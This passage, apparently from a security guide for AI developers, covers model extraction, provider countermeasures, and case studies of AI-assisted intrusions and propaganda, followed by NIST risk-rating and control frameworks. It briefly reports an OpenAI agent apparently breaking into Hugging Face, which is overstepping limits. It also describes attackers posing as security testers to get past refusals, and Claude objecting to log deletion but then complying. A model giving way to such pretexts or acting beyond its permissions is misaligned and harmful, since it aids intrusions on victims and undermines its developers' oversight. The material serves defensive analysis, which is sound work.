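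The case for calling extraction theft rests mainly on how the collector got the answers. American trade secret law allows people to study a product to learn how it works, but not to obtain a secret by misrepresentation. Using false identities or evading regional bans therefore strengthens the provider's case, if what it lost was really a secret. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify than ordinary answers, because the provider takes steps to withhold the reasoning but sells the answers to anyone. The July campaign that OpenAI described is closer to theft than a reseller's client saving 10,000 essays.

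Whether extraction is called a breach of contract or theft affects what a government can do. A contract gives the provider a claim against the account holder, but the claim is worth very little when that person used a false name and lives in another country. Treating extraction as theft of trade secrets could support prosecutions. NSTM-4 promised to share information, help develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare was unimpressed and quoted a letter that called a new campaign "brazen" only weeks after the memorandum. By November OpenAI was asking Congress for legislation and tighter export controls.

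### Giving suspected accounts worse answers

The agencies recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected collectors. Their suggestions include giving less reasoning, reaching the same answer by different but correct routes, changing the style, and switching to a less capable model. Providers shouldn't tell the account holder about the changes, because a collector who knows will move the work to another account.

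Giving a suspected collector slightly worse answers has an advantage over banning the account. After a ban, the collector learns immediately that the provider has found the account, whereas worse answers may enter the training data and waste the money spent on them. The student model is still trained to minimise its divergence from the teacher, but the teacher is now weaker.

The advisory describes collectors using "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to look for this kind of countermeasure, which suggests that it may be hard to hide. The twelve invented accounts checked for it with a few test questions a day. The provider has to keep its changes to the answers small to escape notice, and small changes may do the student model little harm. A collector who checks every answer to a mathematics problem will also discard any that the changes made wrong.

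Even with the second signal in the earlier calculation, about one in five of the accounts still under suspicion belonged to an honest customer. CyberInsider says the agencies advise degrading answers only in high-confidence cases, which would reduce that share but not to zero. If a provider degrades answers for 10,000 accounts and is right about 95% of them, 500 honest customers get worse answers.

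These customers are worse off in one respect than those the provider wrongly bans, who know about the ban and can appeal. A hospital's software team might spend a week looking for a fault in its own code, or accept shallower advice about a drug interaction because it has no reason to suspect that yesterday's answer would have been better. The customers are also paying for a product they aren't getting. SecureWorld observes that, because the advisory is public, any heavy user who gets a poor answer may now wonder whether it was deliberate.

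Forms of degradation such as a change of style or a different correct proof barely affect an honest user, but a weaker model or shorter reasoning can do considerable harm. A provider could start with the milder changes, then ask the customer to prove its identity, and keep the stronger measures for groups of accounts that fail the check. It could also set an expiry date on each decision and have a second person review it, since an innocent customer who doesn't know about the decision can't ask for either.

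The agencies make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, saying that providers should tell them about any change. Providers can do this only for evaluators who have identified themselves. Some evaluators use ordinary accounts so that the provider can't treat them differently from other customers. They send thousands of questions on one topic, repeat them to check for consistency and switch often between models, much as a collector does. If a provider degrades their answers without telling them, they will publish scores that don't reflect the model other customers use.

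## Assessing misuse of a model by its users

A user who misuses a model takes nothing from its developer. The model works as built, and the harm falls on other people. Phishing, fraud and propaganda predate language models, so analysts assessing misuse have to determine what the model added.

### From nine labels to case reports

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described how five state-backed hacking groups had used OpenAI's models. Two of the groups were linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian group, for example, had asked about satellite communications and radar. OpenAI closed the accounts, and Microsoft proposed nine labels for what attackers do with language models, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and "LLM-supported social engineering". The companies had seen no major attack that relied on the models, and OpenAI thought GPT-4 gave attackers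 little beyond what they could already do with existing tools.

The nine labels show where in an attack somebody used a model, but not how much of the work the model did. "LLM-informed reconnaissance" covers both a single question to a chatbot about a think tank and a set of agents that profile ten thousand employees overnight.

Since then the providers have mostly published case reports. A typical report gives the actor a codename and describes their apparent aim, what they did with the model, and what happened to the victims. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) covers an early example, in which a criminal used Claude Code to break into organisations and extort them. Claude chose which data to take and used the victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand.

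Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published reports in the autumn of 2026. The longest is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fake dating apps.

### Four intrusions

The table compares four break-ins in which attackers used AI models. The last two come from Anthropic's September report.

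| Operation | Actor and aim | Techniques | What the model did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code espionage, autumn 2025 | A Chinese state-backed group, according to Anthropic; spying | Research on targets, exploiting weaknesses, collecting logins and data | 80 to 90% of the work | A few successes in about 30 attempts |
| Breach of Mexican government systems, winter 2025–26 | Unidentified; stealing data | Finding weaknesses, writing attack scripts, automating the theft | Planned much of the attack and wrote the scripts | About 150 gigabytes taken; some agencies deny a breach |
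| GTG-20006, 2026 | Russian-speaking operators; spying on Ukraine and its supporters | Phishing, malicious software, hijacked hotel Wi-Fi | Ran most of the routine work; people chose the targets | More than 20 organisations targeted; email stolen from at least eight |
| GTG-50029, spring 2026 | One French-speaking activist; exposing members of a political movement | Stolen API keys, a new flaw in WordPress, hidden backdoors | Managed groups of agents and built the software | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

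In the first and best-known case, people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each attempt, the trade publication MSSP Alert reported in November 2025. The personas the attackers invented for Claude were security company staff testing defences.

The Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered the Mexican case, which MITRE added to ATT&CK in October 2026, by finding records of the attacker's conversations with Claude. Bloomberg reported the company's findings in February 2026. The attacker claimed to be working under a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. Claude objected at first because the attacker wanted to delete logs, whereas a genuine tester documents their work, but it later complied. The attacker also asked ChatGPT for help, so neither provider's logs contain a complete record of the misuse.

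GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic says only that its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments place in Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If they had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, then put it back into use. The operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

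The activist behind GTG-50029, working alone, broke into political parties, media outlets and their suppliers. This person then combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and built a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people connected with the movement by name. Anthropic considers this one of the clearest cases of AI-assisted programming being used for a mass attack on privacy.

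Another group in the report fits Anthropic's earlier warning against judging attackers by their technical sophistication. It targeted about fifty organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

### What "80 to 90% of the work" means

The figure for the Chinese campaign can be read as a saving of labour. If the percentage refers to time, and the team was limited only by its time, then doing 20% of the work itself would let it attack five times as many targets as before, and doing 10% would let it attack ten times as many. The two ends of Anthropic's range would therefore differ by a factor of two in scale.

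With four to six decision points for each of about 30 targets, the whole campaign would have involved about 120 to 180 decisions if every attempt had reached all of them. These included whether to move from studying a target to breaking in, and what data to take. Claude may have sent thousands of requests between two such decisions. Some of that work was wasted, because Claude sometimes reported logins that didn't work.

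Google has since described an attack with even less human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google's analysts named "exploit_agent". It compares widely used software before and after a security patch, infers which flaw the vendor fixed, writes an attack and runs it against systems that still lack the patch. Google believes that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. The stolen data appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education.

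People had still built the system and supplied it with keys to AI services. "No human in the loop" describes how the attack ran, not who decided its purpose. Anthropic found in September that even in highly automated operations, people generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money. It also found that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. The percentage of the work done by the model therefore doesn't measure how much harm an operation caused.

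### The same label at any speed

Anthropic calls the difference a model makes "uplift" and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. ATT&CK labels don't capture speed, as CISA's alert about agent tools illustrated, or scale.

One member of the ShinyHunters extortion group, for example, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Under ATT&CK, this would count as a search for unsecured credentials, and so would searching a single app by hand. At ten minutes per app, searching them all by hand would take one person 300,000 hours, or about 150 working years.

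Those 150 years do not measure the model's contribution, however. The search ran on ten rented machines and used TruffleHog, an existing program for finding exposed secrets. A good programmer could have built something like it without AI, perhaps in a few weeks. The model's contribution should be judged by comparing that programmer's time with the time the criminal needed with Claude, but nobody has measured either. Most claims about uplift have this problem, because the same attacker never carries out the same attack both with a model and without one.

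Speed is easier to establish because the logs are timestamped. Another intrusion by the group went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's September report in which attackers used agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Either attack could start and finish overnight, before a security team that reviews alerts each morning had seen any of them.

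### Which stages become cheaper

In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed a more systematic way to estimate uplift. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues examine the kill chain to find the stages where AI reduces the effort or resources an attacker needs. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked out seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and denial of service. In these attacks, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time or need the rarest skills. They then wrote 50 challenges to test whether a model could do the work.

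The bottlenecks matter because saving time elsewhere hardly changes the total. Suppose an intrusion takes 200 hours of skilled work, including 120 to find a flaw and build an attack on it and 5 to write convincing emails. A model that writes the emails ten times faster saves 4.5 hours, about 2% of the total, while one that halves the work on the flaw and the attack saves 60 hours, or 30%.

DeepMind concluded at the time that models on their own were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough abilities. The cases of 2026 suggest that at least two bottlenecks have since become much less restrictive.

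One misuse is finding security flaws and building attacks on them. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first attack on a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The group with the two students in Hunan used an automated workflow to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws, but the count covers all exploited zero-days, and Google doesn't attribute each one to AI.

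Volume can be misleading here too. Within days of PHP's developers fixing two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

The other bottleneck is replacing tools that defenders have learned to recognise. Tools are near the top of Bianco's Pyramid of Pain because attackers used to need days or weeks to rebuild them. GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild its tools. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker could now evade new detections faster than defenders write them, "at least in theory". If this becomes common, tools will belong lower on the pyramid.

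Cheaper attacks also change who the victims are. If a break-in costs a criminal $5,000 in labour and brings in $2,000 on average, the target isn't worth attacking. When the cost falls to $500, the same target becomes profitable. DeepMind's method can show that a cost has fallen, but an analyst still has to work out who would take advantage of it.

### How far propaganda travels

Cost is less useful for judging propaganda, because a thousand articles achieve nothing if nobody reads them. Investigators usually rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution in 2020. It measures how far the content has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it.

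| Category | What has happened | An operation that its provider rated there in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | None of those discussed here |
| Two | It appears on several platforms but stays within its own circle, or spreads to new communities on one platform | A French advertising company's network of fake news sites |
| Three | It spreads to new communities on several platforms | An automated fake-news operation in Bangladesh |
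| Four | Mainstream media carry it | A Russian operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | None of those discussed here |

The French network is easy to rate. It had about 70 fake news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 accounts that posted comments. Claude wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The content appeared on both websites and X, which rules out Category One. Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with it, which puts the network in Category Two. The network would have received the same rating with a tenth as many articles.

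Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes nearly the opposite case: Dark Clark, the first operation OpenAI has disrupted that it rated Category Five. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it for campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of the published material came from researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to make some fake leaked documents.

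The rating applies to the whole operation. A headline that combined "ChatGPT" with "Category Five" would suggest that AI had persuaded a great many people, when the operators used it mainly for office paperwork. Some of the claims of success also come from the operators themselves, who had reason to exaggerate when reporting to their boss.

Different investigators may also apply the scale differently. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation as Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. By Nimmo's definition that is Category Two, the rating Anthropic gave a Malaysian operation with about a thousand fake accounts and no breakout. The Central African case is hard to rate for another reason. Much of its content aired on a radio station that, according to the investigative project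 All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded. A move to broadcasting counts on the scale as a sign that a story has caught on, but an operator with its own radio station can broadcast a story that hasn't.

A category rating is better than a count of posts, and investigators can check it against public material without seeing any prompts. However, even a Category Six rating wouldn't show that anybody changed their mind.

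### Who can check the reports?

Most of what the public knows about misuse comes from companies that sell the models, and each company sees only its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write 1,500 image prompts, but Claude couldn't generate the images, so another company's model probably did. A provider's estimate of what "the model" contributed usually refers only to its own model.

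The providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Google's quarterly reports show how this selection can affect tone. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". The May 2026 edition described a move to "industrial-scale" use, and the title of the November 2026 edition describes attackers crossing "a significant threshold". All three may be right, since the technology is changing quickly, but a reader can't tell from reports of new developments how common any of this misuse is.

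Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that about two thirds of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. The proportion among all accounts misused this way could be quite different, because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and people who ask openly for malware are easier to catch than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet of stolen names.

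Anthropic's statement that it found no cyber misuse of its Fable and Mythos models deserves similar caution. The safeguards on those models may be working, but undetected misuse would produce the same result. Mythos also came out only in April 2026, four months before the period ended.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and other outside researchers complained more sharply that the November 2025 espionage report contained no indicators, so other companies couldn't search their own networks for the same intruders. This complaint was fair, since security companies routinely publish indicators with claims of this kind. Several of the researchers also doubted the figure of 80 to 90%.

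The September 2026 report does better, listing internet addresses, domains and names of malicious programs for many of its cases. Other organisations have also confirmed parts of it. Microsoft had described GTG-20006's hotel Wi-Fi method in July, and All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led to the Central African operation. Google has a further advantage because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins on victims' networks, where its analysts can see attacks that didn't use a Google model.

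Indicators can confirm that an attack took place and that a certain server was involved, but not that a model did 85% of the work, because only the provider has the logs that would show this. An outside reviewer would need to see the conversations, with victims' details removed, and a definition of what the percentage measures. The Mexican case shows that such a review is feasible, since Gambit's researchers read the attacker's conversations without working for either provider.

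### Testers who look like attackers

A security tester who has a client's permission asks a model for much the same help as an attacker would. Both want to know which services a company exposes to the internet, which of them have known flaws and how to exploit those flaws. The attackers in the 2025 espionage case and the Mexican case took advantage of this similarity by posing as testers.

Intruders and authorised testers also use the same tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders using agent programs designed for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. One of these programs, PentAGI, appears in both Google's and Anthropic's cases. Anyone can download it, so its presence in a log is weak evidence about the user's intent.

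Analysts can also mistake research for crime. When the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that uses a language model, it first took the program for an active threat. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that the university's researchers had built it as a demonstration.

The distinction between testers and attackers is even harder to draw for one ShinyHunters affiliate, who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. This person was both a tester and an attacker of the same companies, so sorting users into one group or the other would fail.

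Judging the conduct makes more sense than judging the person. A tester should be able to show the owner's written permission and which systems it covers. Testers usually take just enough data to prove that a flaw exists, while this group took more than a terabyte from one victim. Testers also keep records of their work, as Claude pointed out to the attacker in Mexico. None of these signs is conclusive, and an attacker can forge a permission letter. But if a provider asks for one, the attacker has to tell a lie that the provider can check, and honest testers will usually have the letter ready.

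Much of the evidence that distinguishes security testers from state-backed spies arrives late. At the first request, a provider may have no way to tell them apart, and refusing both will mostly hurt testers, who are far more numerous. Early requests in propaganda cases look even more ordinary. An employee of a Russian state broadcaster used Claude to write captions and short headlines, which is routine work in any newsroom.

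Some incidents involve no hostile user. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was OpenAI's, according to Otto, and apparently wasn't aiming at specific targets. An analyst who classified this incident as misuse would look for a culprit's motive that may not exist.

### Models that no provider can see

Developers cannot see how people use models they have downloaded and run on their own computers, just as they cannot see how a thief uses stolen weights. Exploit_agent used locally hosted models alongside the providers' own, so some of its work was invisible to every AI company. This is the most serious gap in the evidence because it could also distort trends. If bans drove attackers to downloadable models, the providers would report less misuse while the number of victims stayed the same.

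The victims' networks still hold evidence. Google's investigators recovered exploit_agent's code, its configuration file and stolen data from a server the attackers had used. The configuration file had a note in Russian about where to enter API keys. This note and other comments in the code are the basis for calling the operators Russian-speaking. Google did not name a group or state, which seems right because anyone can write or copy a comment in Russian. The system also left many forensic traces because its makers had preferred speed to stealth, and a stealthier one might have gone unnoticed.

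Providers may still see a good part of serious misuse. Criminals work hard to steal access to commercial models, which would make little sense if free ones served them equally well. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, without success. This argument will weaken if downloadable models catch up, and it hardly applies to crimes such as romance fraud, for which an older model may be good enough.

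Stolen access also makes misuse harder to trace to the person responsible. GTG-50029 operated for a month using other people's API keys, switching between them so that its requests mixed with those of the rightful owners. In such cases the provider's logs contain every prompt, but list it under an innocent customer's name.

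## Rating the risk, choosing controls and testing them

A developer that has assessed theft, extraction and misuse must then divide one security budget among them, weighing a theft that may never happen against daily abuse. Many organisations use NIST's Special Publication 800-30, the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), to rank threats by combining ratings of likelihood and impact.

### Rating the adversary

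NIST rates hostile actors on capability, intent and targeting. Each scale has five levels, which also correspond to scores from 0 to 100. This table gives shortened descriptions of the levels.

| Level | Score | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 96–100 | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can keep up many coordinated attacks | To cripple or destroy a core function from inside the systems | Persistent; uses what earlier attacks revealed; includes particular staff, suppliers or partners |
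| High | 80–95 | Sophisticated, with significant resources | To impede critical parts of a core function, now or later, while staying hidden | Persistent; uses reconnaissance of one organisation |
| Moderate | 21–79 | Moderate skill and resources | To take or alter specific sensitive information from a foothold, while avoiding notice | Persistent; uses public information |
| Low | 5–20 | Limited | To take sensitive information or hijack resources, without caring who notices | Any easy target within a class of valuable organisations |
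| Very low | 0–4 | Very limited | To hijack, disrupt or deface, without caring who notices | Perhaps nobody in particular |

The intent scale ranks sabotage above theft. A spy agency determined to steal a model's weights without the developer ever finding out is rated only Moderate, because it doesn't intend to damage anything.

The scale also fits paying customers poorly, although NIST lists competitors and customers among its hostile threat sources. A competitor that buys answers through an API has no foothold in the developer's systems, which a Moderate rating requires, and it takes great care to avoid notice, which rules out Low. NIST invites organisations to adapt the scales, and an AI developer probably should. It could, for instance, rate intent by how much the adversary would spend or risk to succeed.

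### Three threats to one developer

Suppose a developer has 400 staff, sells access to one leading model, and protects its weights at about the third of RAND's five security levels. Its analyst uses NIST's unmodified scales to rate three threats for the coming year.

| Input | Weight theft by a state | Extraction by a competitor | Misuse by criminals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Very high | High | Moderate |
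| Intent | Moderate | Moderate, as the nearest fit | Low |
| Targeting | High | Moderate | Low |
| Likelihood that someone tries | High | Very high | Very high |
| Likelihood of harm if they try | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| **Overall likelihood** | Moderate | Very high | High |
| Impact | Very high | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Risk** | High | Moderate | Moderate |

The analyst fills in the first five rows and the impact by judgement. NIST has no formula for turning capability, intent and targeting into a likelihood that someone will attempt an attack, so threat intelligence matters most for this estimate. State-linked groups regularly break into technology companies, which supports rating that likelihood High for the first threat. If they try, harm is only Moderately likely, because a single operation may fail even though security at that level isn't designed to stop a state.

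The other two rows come from NIST's lookup tables. In the first table, a High likelihood that someone tries the attack and a Moderate likelihood that it causes harm give a Moderate overall likelihood. In the second, Moderate likelihood and Very High impact give High risk. Once the overall likelihood reaches High, the risk rating equals the impact rating, so extraction, with its Moderate impact, is rated Moderate risk even if it is almost certain to happen.

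Extraction and misuse have the same risk rating. To break ties, NIST suggests asking how much of the harm would come later, how much would build up over repeated events, and whether one event would lead to others. The last question also matters for weight theft, since a stolen copy has no filters and can make misuse easier.

### How the ranking moves

Here is what happens to the ratings when the analyst changes one judgement and leaves the rest alone:

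| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Weight theft would have one severe effect instead of several, so its impact is High | Theft falls to Moderate, and all three threats tie |
| Better security lowers the likelihood of harm from attempted weight theft to Low | Theft stays at High |
| The analyst treats a year of misuse as one event, with High impact | Misuse rises to High, level with theft |
| The analyst counts only the harm that misuse does to the developer, which is Low | Misuse falls to Low |

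The first change depends on whether a theft would have a "severe or catastrophic" effect, which NIST defines as High impact, or "multiple severe or catastrophic" effects, which it defines as Very high. Careful people could easily disagree about that. Because of the second change, the developer could spend millions on making theft harder without changing the rating.

The last two changes concern what to count. NIST's impact scale includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, so an analyst who follows it can't dismiss fraud because the victims are outside the analyst's organisation. NIST also allows analysts to treat repeated harm as a single event with a cumulative impact. This seems the better choice for misuse, because one phishing email is too small an event to budget for.

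### What the labels hide

Ratings like these are ordinal, meaning they put things in order but don't measure the distance between them. An impact of Very high is worse than Moderate, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. NIST also offers a simpler set of scores, from 0 for Very low to 10 for Very high. Multiplying these scores gives a result that looks more precise than it is, because an impact score of 10 doesn't mean twice the damage of a 5.

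The levels are also very uneven. Moderate covers scores from 21 to 79, and High starts at 80. NIST warns that assigning a borderline risk to one level or the other can significantly affect priorities.

One of NIST's lookup tables is wrong if the scores are probabilities. Suppose an adversary is almost certain to try (96–100%) but unlikely to do harm (5–20%). The chance of both is at most 20%, which is Low, yet the table gives Moderate. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* recalculates the table by multiplying the ends of the two ranges and taking the midpoint. For weight theft after the security improvements, the ranges are 80–95% and 5–20%. Their product runs from 4% to 19%, with a midpoint of 11.5%, which is Low. The risk rating then falls from High to Moderate, so it now reflects the improvements.

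NIST explains in a footnote that these likelihoods are scores assigned by assessors' judgement, not likelihoods in the strict statistical sense. That removes the contradiction but leaves unclear what "Moderate" means. NIST also lets organisations choose how to combine the two likelihoods, for example by taking the higher, the lower or a weighted average, as long as they state the rule. If they take the higher, theft of model weights by a state becomes a Very high risk. Nobody can compare two companies' ratings without knowing the rule each used.

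### Expected loss

The main alternative is to estimate how often something will happen and what it will cost, and then multiply. With invented figures, the developer's estimates for a year might look like this:

| Threat | Estimate | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight theft by a state | 30% chance of losing $200 million | $60 million |
| Extraction by a competitor | Near certainty of losing $45 million | $45 million |
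| Misuse by criminals | 400 cases at $50,000 each, mostly paid by the victims | $20 million |

Numerical estimates let people see which disagreements matter. Theft ranks first if its probability is above 22.5%, because 22.5% of $200 million is $45 million. A control that costs $12 million a year and halves the probability pays for itself if that probability is above 12%. The team can then debate whether the probability is above 12%, which is more useful than debating whether the risk "feels" High. The ratings are too coarse to show this, since a Moderate likelihood could mean an expected loss anywhere from $42 million to $158 million.

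Multiplying guesses doesn't make them more accurate, though, and no public record is available for estimating how often states steal model weights. If the plausible range is 3% to 40%, the expected loss is between $6 million and $80 million, and a report should give that range.

An average can also obscure the risk of a loss the company could not survive. A certain loss of $60 million and a 30% chance of losing $200 million have the same expected value, but a company with $150 million in reserve could absorb only the $60 million loss. Analysts can estimate this risk by simulating thousands of possible years and counting how often the losses exceed what the company could bear.

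The $200 million figure also excludes harm to national security, which was part of the reason for rating the impact Very high. Because people tend to leave out harms they can't price, a sensible compromise is to compare controls in money and describe the unpriced harms in writing.

Rating risks in money also helps people outside the security team. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends passing risks up from individual systems to the whole enterprise through risk registers, which list each risk with details such as its rating and planned response. A board that sees a security risk rated "High" next to a $60 million currency risk can't easily tell which is larger.

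### Outcomes that call for threat intelligence

After ranking the threats, the developer has to choose what to do about them. Version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The outcomes most relevant to threat intelligence are in the risk assessment part of "identify".

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, went through all 106 outcomes and added advice for AI. They divided the subject into three focus areas:

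- **Secure** covers protecting AI systems, together with their data and supply chains.
- **Defend** covers using AI to improve an organisation's own security.
- **Thwart** covers withstanding attackers who use AI.

Each outcome has a proposed priority in each area. A 1 means high, a 2 means moderate and a 3 means "foundational", which isn't intended to mean low.

| Outcome | What the organisation does | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
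| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID.RA-02 | Receives threat intelligence from sharing forums and other sources | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ID.RA-03 | Identifies and records internal and external threats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ID.RA-04 | Identifies and records likelihoods and potential impacts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ID.RA-05 | Uses all this to understand the risk and set priorities | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ID.RA-06 | Chooses, plans and tracks its responses | 3 | 2 | 1 |
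| ID.RA-10 | Assesses critical suppliers before buying from them | 3 | 3 | 2 |

ID.RA-02 only requires a company to receive threat intelligence, so the company could achieve it by subscribing to a feed that nobody reads. ID.RA-05 requires the company to use the intelligence, but the draft rates that outcome only 3 under Secure, the least urgent of the three levels. The draft is more helpful on where to find intelligence. It recommends ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, and notes that new jailbreaks and prompt injection methods are more likely to appear in AI research journals than in the usual security sources.

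Megas and colleagues call the priorities subjective and expect organisations to change them. An AI developer has good reason to raise the priority of assessing suppliers, because the intruders at Fireworks AI got in through a cloud provider.

Misuse by customers doesn't fit well into any of the three areas. Thwart covers attacks on the organisation itself, but a customer who uses the developer's model to defraud a stranger isn't attacking the developer's systems. Developers can still use the outcomes for monitoring and response, but they have to supply most of the detail themselves.

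### What the January 2026 workshop wanted changed

NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2026, and participants generally supported it. According to NIST, they asked for more examples about AI agents, more use cases, and filterable or machine-readable formats. The last request was reasonable because the draft consists of long static tables.

They also asked NIST not to make the guidelines too specific, because the technology changes quickly. This request is hard to reconcile with the demand for examples and for material that small organisations can apply. NIST could keep the outcomes general, publish the examples separately and replace them more often.

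Another complaint came from the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, which asked NIST to distinguish cybersecurity risks from broader problems such as bias and hallucination, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The draft does blur them. Its general advice on ID.RA-05 is to prioritise controls to "reduce high risk AI errors", although a model can make a serious error without any attacker. An analyst who mixes the two may fill a threat register with errors that no adversary caused.

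NIST received more than 1,400 comments from the workshop and the public consultation. It held three online sessions in April and May to work on the content and usability, and had planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, renamed to match the government's new term for AI, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The December 2025 version therefore remains the one to use, though its priorities may change.

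### From a threat to its controls

A control is a specific way to achieve an outcome. The main catalogue of controls is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). It covers hostile attacks, foreign intelligence services, human error and natural disasters, so a developer needs some way to pick out the controls that matter for AI.

For this purpose, NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to a particular situation by selecting controls and adding detail. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), and NIST now calls it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

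NIST has been slow to publish the overlays. It aimed to release the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025 and to continue one use case at a time. In its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), NIST asked for comments on the proposed structure and an initial selection of controls. At the end of May 2026, the publications list on its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) page included no overlay. The overlay for developers would be the most useful against weight theft. Predictive AI, which scores or labels things, has little to do with the three threats here.

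MITRE's SAFE-AI framework starts from the threats instead. It links threats from ATLAS to the SP 800-53 controls they affect, and groups them by the part of the system concerned: its environment, the AI platform, the model or the data. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* is similar but larger, mapping 51 weaknesses of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks. These links save a great deal of searching, but they show only that a control is relevant to a threat, not how much protection it gives.

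To choose controls against the theft of model weights, for example, an analyst starts with the ATLAS technique "exfiltration via cyber means", adds the earlier steps of the theft and the possibility that someone copies the weights to a portable drive, and looks for a control for each. The controls below are one reasonable selection.

| Step in the theft | SP 800-53 control | What the developer has to decide |
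| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the weights | Information location (CM-12) | Which copies exist, including those from old experiments |
| Use an employee's account | Least privilege (AC-6) | Whose work requires reading the weights |
| Copy the file | Dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) | Which actions need a second person's approval |
| Carry it out on a drive | Media use (MP-7) | Which machines accept portable drives |
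| Send it out over the network | Prevent exfiltration (SC-7(10)) | How much data may leave, and how often to test the limit |

The decisions in the last column determine whether the controls work. A developer that limits outgoing traffic to 10 gigabits per second has technically implemented the last control, but a thief could still send a terabyte in 13 minutes. Threat intelligence helps developers make these decisions. For instance, if state-backed groups mostly log in with real credentials, it makes sense to spend more on dual authorisation than on looking for malware.

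The catalogue is less useful against extraction, because the person collecting the model's outputs has permission to use it. Identity proofing (IA-12) and monitoring accounts for atypical usage (part of AC-2) are relevant, but NIST wrote them to catch people pretending to be legitimate users. The joint advisory on distillation has more specific mitigations for coordinated customers.

### Why a full coverage map proves little

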